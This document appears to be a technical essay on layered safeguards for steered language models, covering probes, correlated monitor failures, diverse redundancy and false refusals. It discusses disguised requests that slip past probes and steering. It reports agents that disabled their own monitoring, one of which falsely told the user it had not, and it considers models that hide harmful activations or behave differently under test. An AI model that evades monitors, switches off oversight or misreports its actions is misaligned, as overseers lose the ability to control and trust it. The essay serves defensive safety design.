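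Probes and steering vectors often use the same activations, and developers may extract both from similar examples. A disguise that makes a harmful request look harmless to the probe may also move its activation to where the steering vector has little effect. Catching more of these requests would then reduce harmful replies less than the developer expects. If steering lowers the rate of harmful replies from 60% to 10% (s), reducing the share of requests the monitor misses (e) from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the overall rate from 50% to 20%. If steering lowers the rate only to 50% on disguised requests, the same improvement in the monitor lowers the overall rate from 58% to 52%.

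Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Littlewood and Strigini give the general formula. If monitors A and B miss shares Q_A and Q_B of attacks, and their errors are independent for any particular attack, then

chance that both miss = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two monitors tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each tends to miss attacks that the other catches. In this example, half the attacks are plain and half are disguised, and every monitor misses 20% of attacks on average.

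| | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1% | 39% | 20% |
| Second probe | 1% | 39% | 20% |
| Text check | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| Both probes miss | 0.01% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Probe and text check both miss | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% |

Multiplying the average miss rates would give a joint miss rate of 4% for either pair. The two probes' joint miss rate is higher than that, and an attacker can double it to 15.2% by using only disguised requests. The joint miss rate for the probe and the text check is ten times lower than 4%, and an attacker can't raise it by changing the mix of attacks. Littlewood and Strigini call this approach "tailored diversity", in which each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

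*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks on an AI agent's actions, run before the actions are carried out, miss the same ones. The test included 560 actions that should be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the patterns and one judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

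Yang's test didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knows the patterns can write a command that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked in a collection they weren't written for. The experiment supports combining different kinds of checks, but the 1.3% isn't a worst-case rate.

Using models from different companies may not provide enough diversity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial overlap in the failures. The paper adds that models' errors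 become more correlated as the models get more capable. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even very different models can fail together if they all read the same faulty evidence.

### Diverse redundancy for a language model

Nuclear engineers deal with common-cause failure by combining redundancy with diversity. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, describe plants with several parallel channels of different design. Each channel reads the plant's data separately and can shut the reactor down alone.

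To find shared causes, Bansal and colleagues draw a graph in which an arrow from one component to another means that a fault can spread along it. They count two components as independent if no path of arrows leads from one to the other, but they also have to check for a common source that leads to both. In a steered language model, the early layers feed the probe, the steered layers and the reply, so a disguise that works on the early layers can affect all three. The table lists some additions that depend less on those layers, and one that depends on them no less.

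| Additional safeguard | What it reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifier | the request or the reply | the text may look harmless too |
| Fixed rules on an agent's commands | the command it is about to run | harmful commands that match no rule |
| Account-level review | alarms across many conversations | it acts only after several attempts |
| Weak always-on correction | nothing, if its strength is fixed | the disguise may weaken its effect |

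A separate text classifier was the best of the seven safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests. It cut one attack's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. A different attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier, so the 3% figure applies only to the first attack.

Rules that check commands suit agents better than chatbots, because commands have a fixed form and the rules can check them before they run. Yang took four judges and, for each possible set of three, compared adding rules with adding the remaining judge. Across the four sets, the rules stopped 86 actions that the three judges had let through, while the remaining judge stopped 22. If sending a case to a person counts as stopping it, the figures are 31 and 21. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rules' own misses by 20% but caught nothing that the three judges had missed. The value of a new check therefore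 depends on what it adds to the existing ones.

Account-level review makes use of an attacker's failed attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance e of evading the monitor, the average number of alarms before the first success is

(1 − e) / e

This averages 19 alarms when e is 0.05, enough for a reviewer to notice. An innocent user who sends 100 requests to a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has only about a 0.3% chance of raising five or more alarms, if the errors are independent. People who work in computer security would raise more false alarms. But when e is 0.8, the average is only a quarter of an alarm, so this kind of review is effective against attackers who are still searching for a way past the monitor, but not against those who already have one.

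Review may also come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that the company's conversation monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor flags it. OpenAI advises developers to keep other safeguards in place.

Adding a weak correction that is always on, alongside the switch, would limit the damage when the monitor misses a risky request. Suppose this correction reduced harmful replies from 60% to 45% on requests that evade the monitor, but made 0.5% of harmless requests fail. In a million requests, 1,000 of them risky, it would cause about 5,000 harmless requests to fail.

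| Share that evades the monitor | Harmful replies, switch alone | Harmful replies, with weak correction | Extra failures per harmful reply prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125 | 118 | 659 |
| 80% | 500 | 380 | 41 |

The correction therefore mainly protects against widespread evasion. It is also the addition most exposed to common-cause failure, because the disguise that evades the switch could weaken the correction too. If 55% of evading requests still got a harmful reply as a result, the correction would prevent 40 harmful replies instead of 120. A developer could reduce this risk by making the correction from different examples and applying it at a different layer, but would have to test whether its failures differ from the switch's.

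Every additional check can raise false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned each safeguard that had an adjustable threshold to block only 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. On harder harmless prompts, the safeguards' individual false-refusal rates implied a combined rate of 60%, but the assembled system's actual rate was 83%. Refusing whenever any check fires, as a reactor can shut down when any channel raises an alarm, could make a chatbot useless. The developer can instead give the less reliable checks a milder response, such as logging the case or asking a larger model.

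### The model as a possible adversary

So far the attacker has been a user, but a model might also work against its monitor. It could interfere with the monitoring software, or do something harmful while its activations look harmless. A developer who trained a model to lower a probe's score could accidentally teach it to hide harmful behaviour from the probe.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring during coding work. One took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor while copying a program's design and then told the user it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not established whether the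 agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight. Neither case involved disguised activations. The immediate lesson for a steering system is that an agent shouldn't have permission to change the gate, its threshold or its logs. Mohan and colleagues use separate hardware for the same purpose in a factory.

Separate hardware doesn't prevent disguised activations, because the model still computes the numbers the probe reads. A developer also can't estimate e reliably from tests if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's confidence in its own output can't serve as an independent check, since it shares the model's blind spots. Probing is less direct than asking the model how confident it is, but it also depends on what the model represents. If the developer suspects the model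 itself, halting the model or switching to a separate system is a better fallback than steering.

Checks on text also have limits. The Stack reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm and says there is "no substitute" for it. Rules that inspect an agent's commands don't rely on its reasoning or activations, so they can still block a forbidden command when both look harmless.
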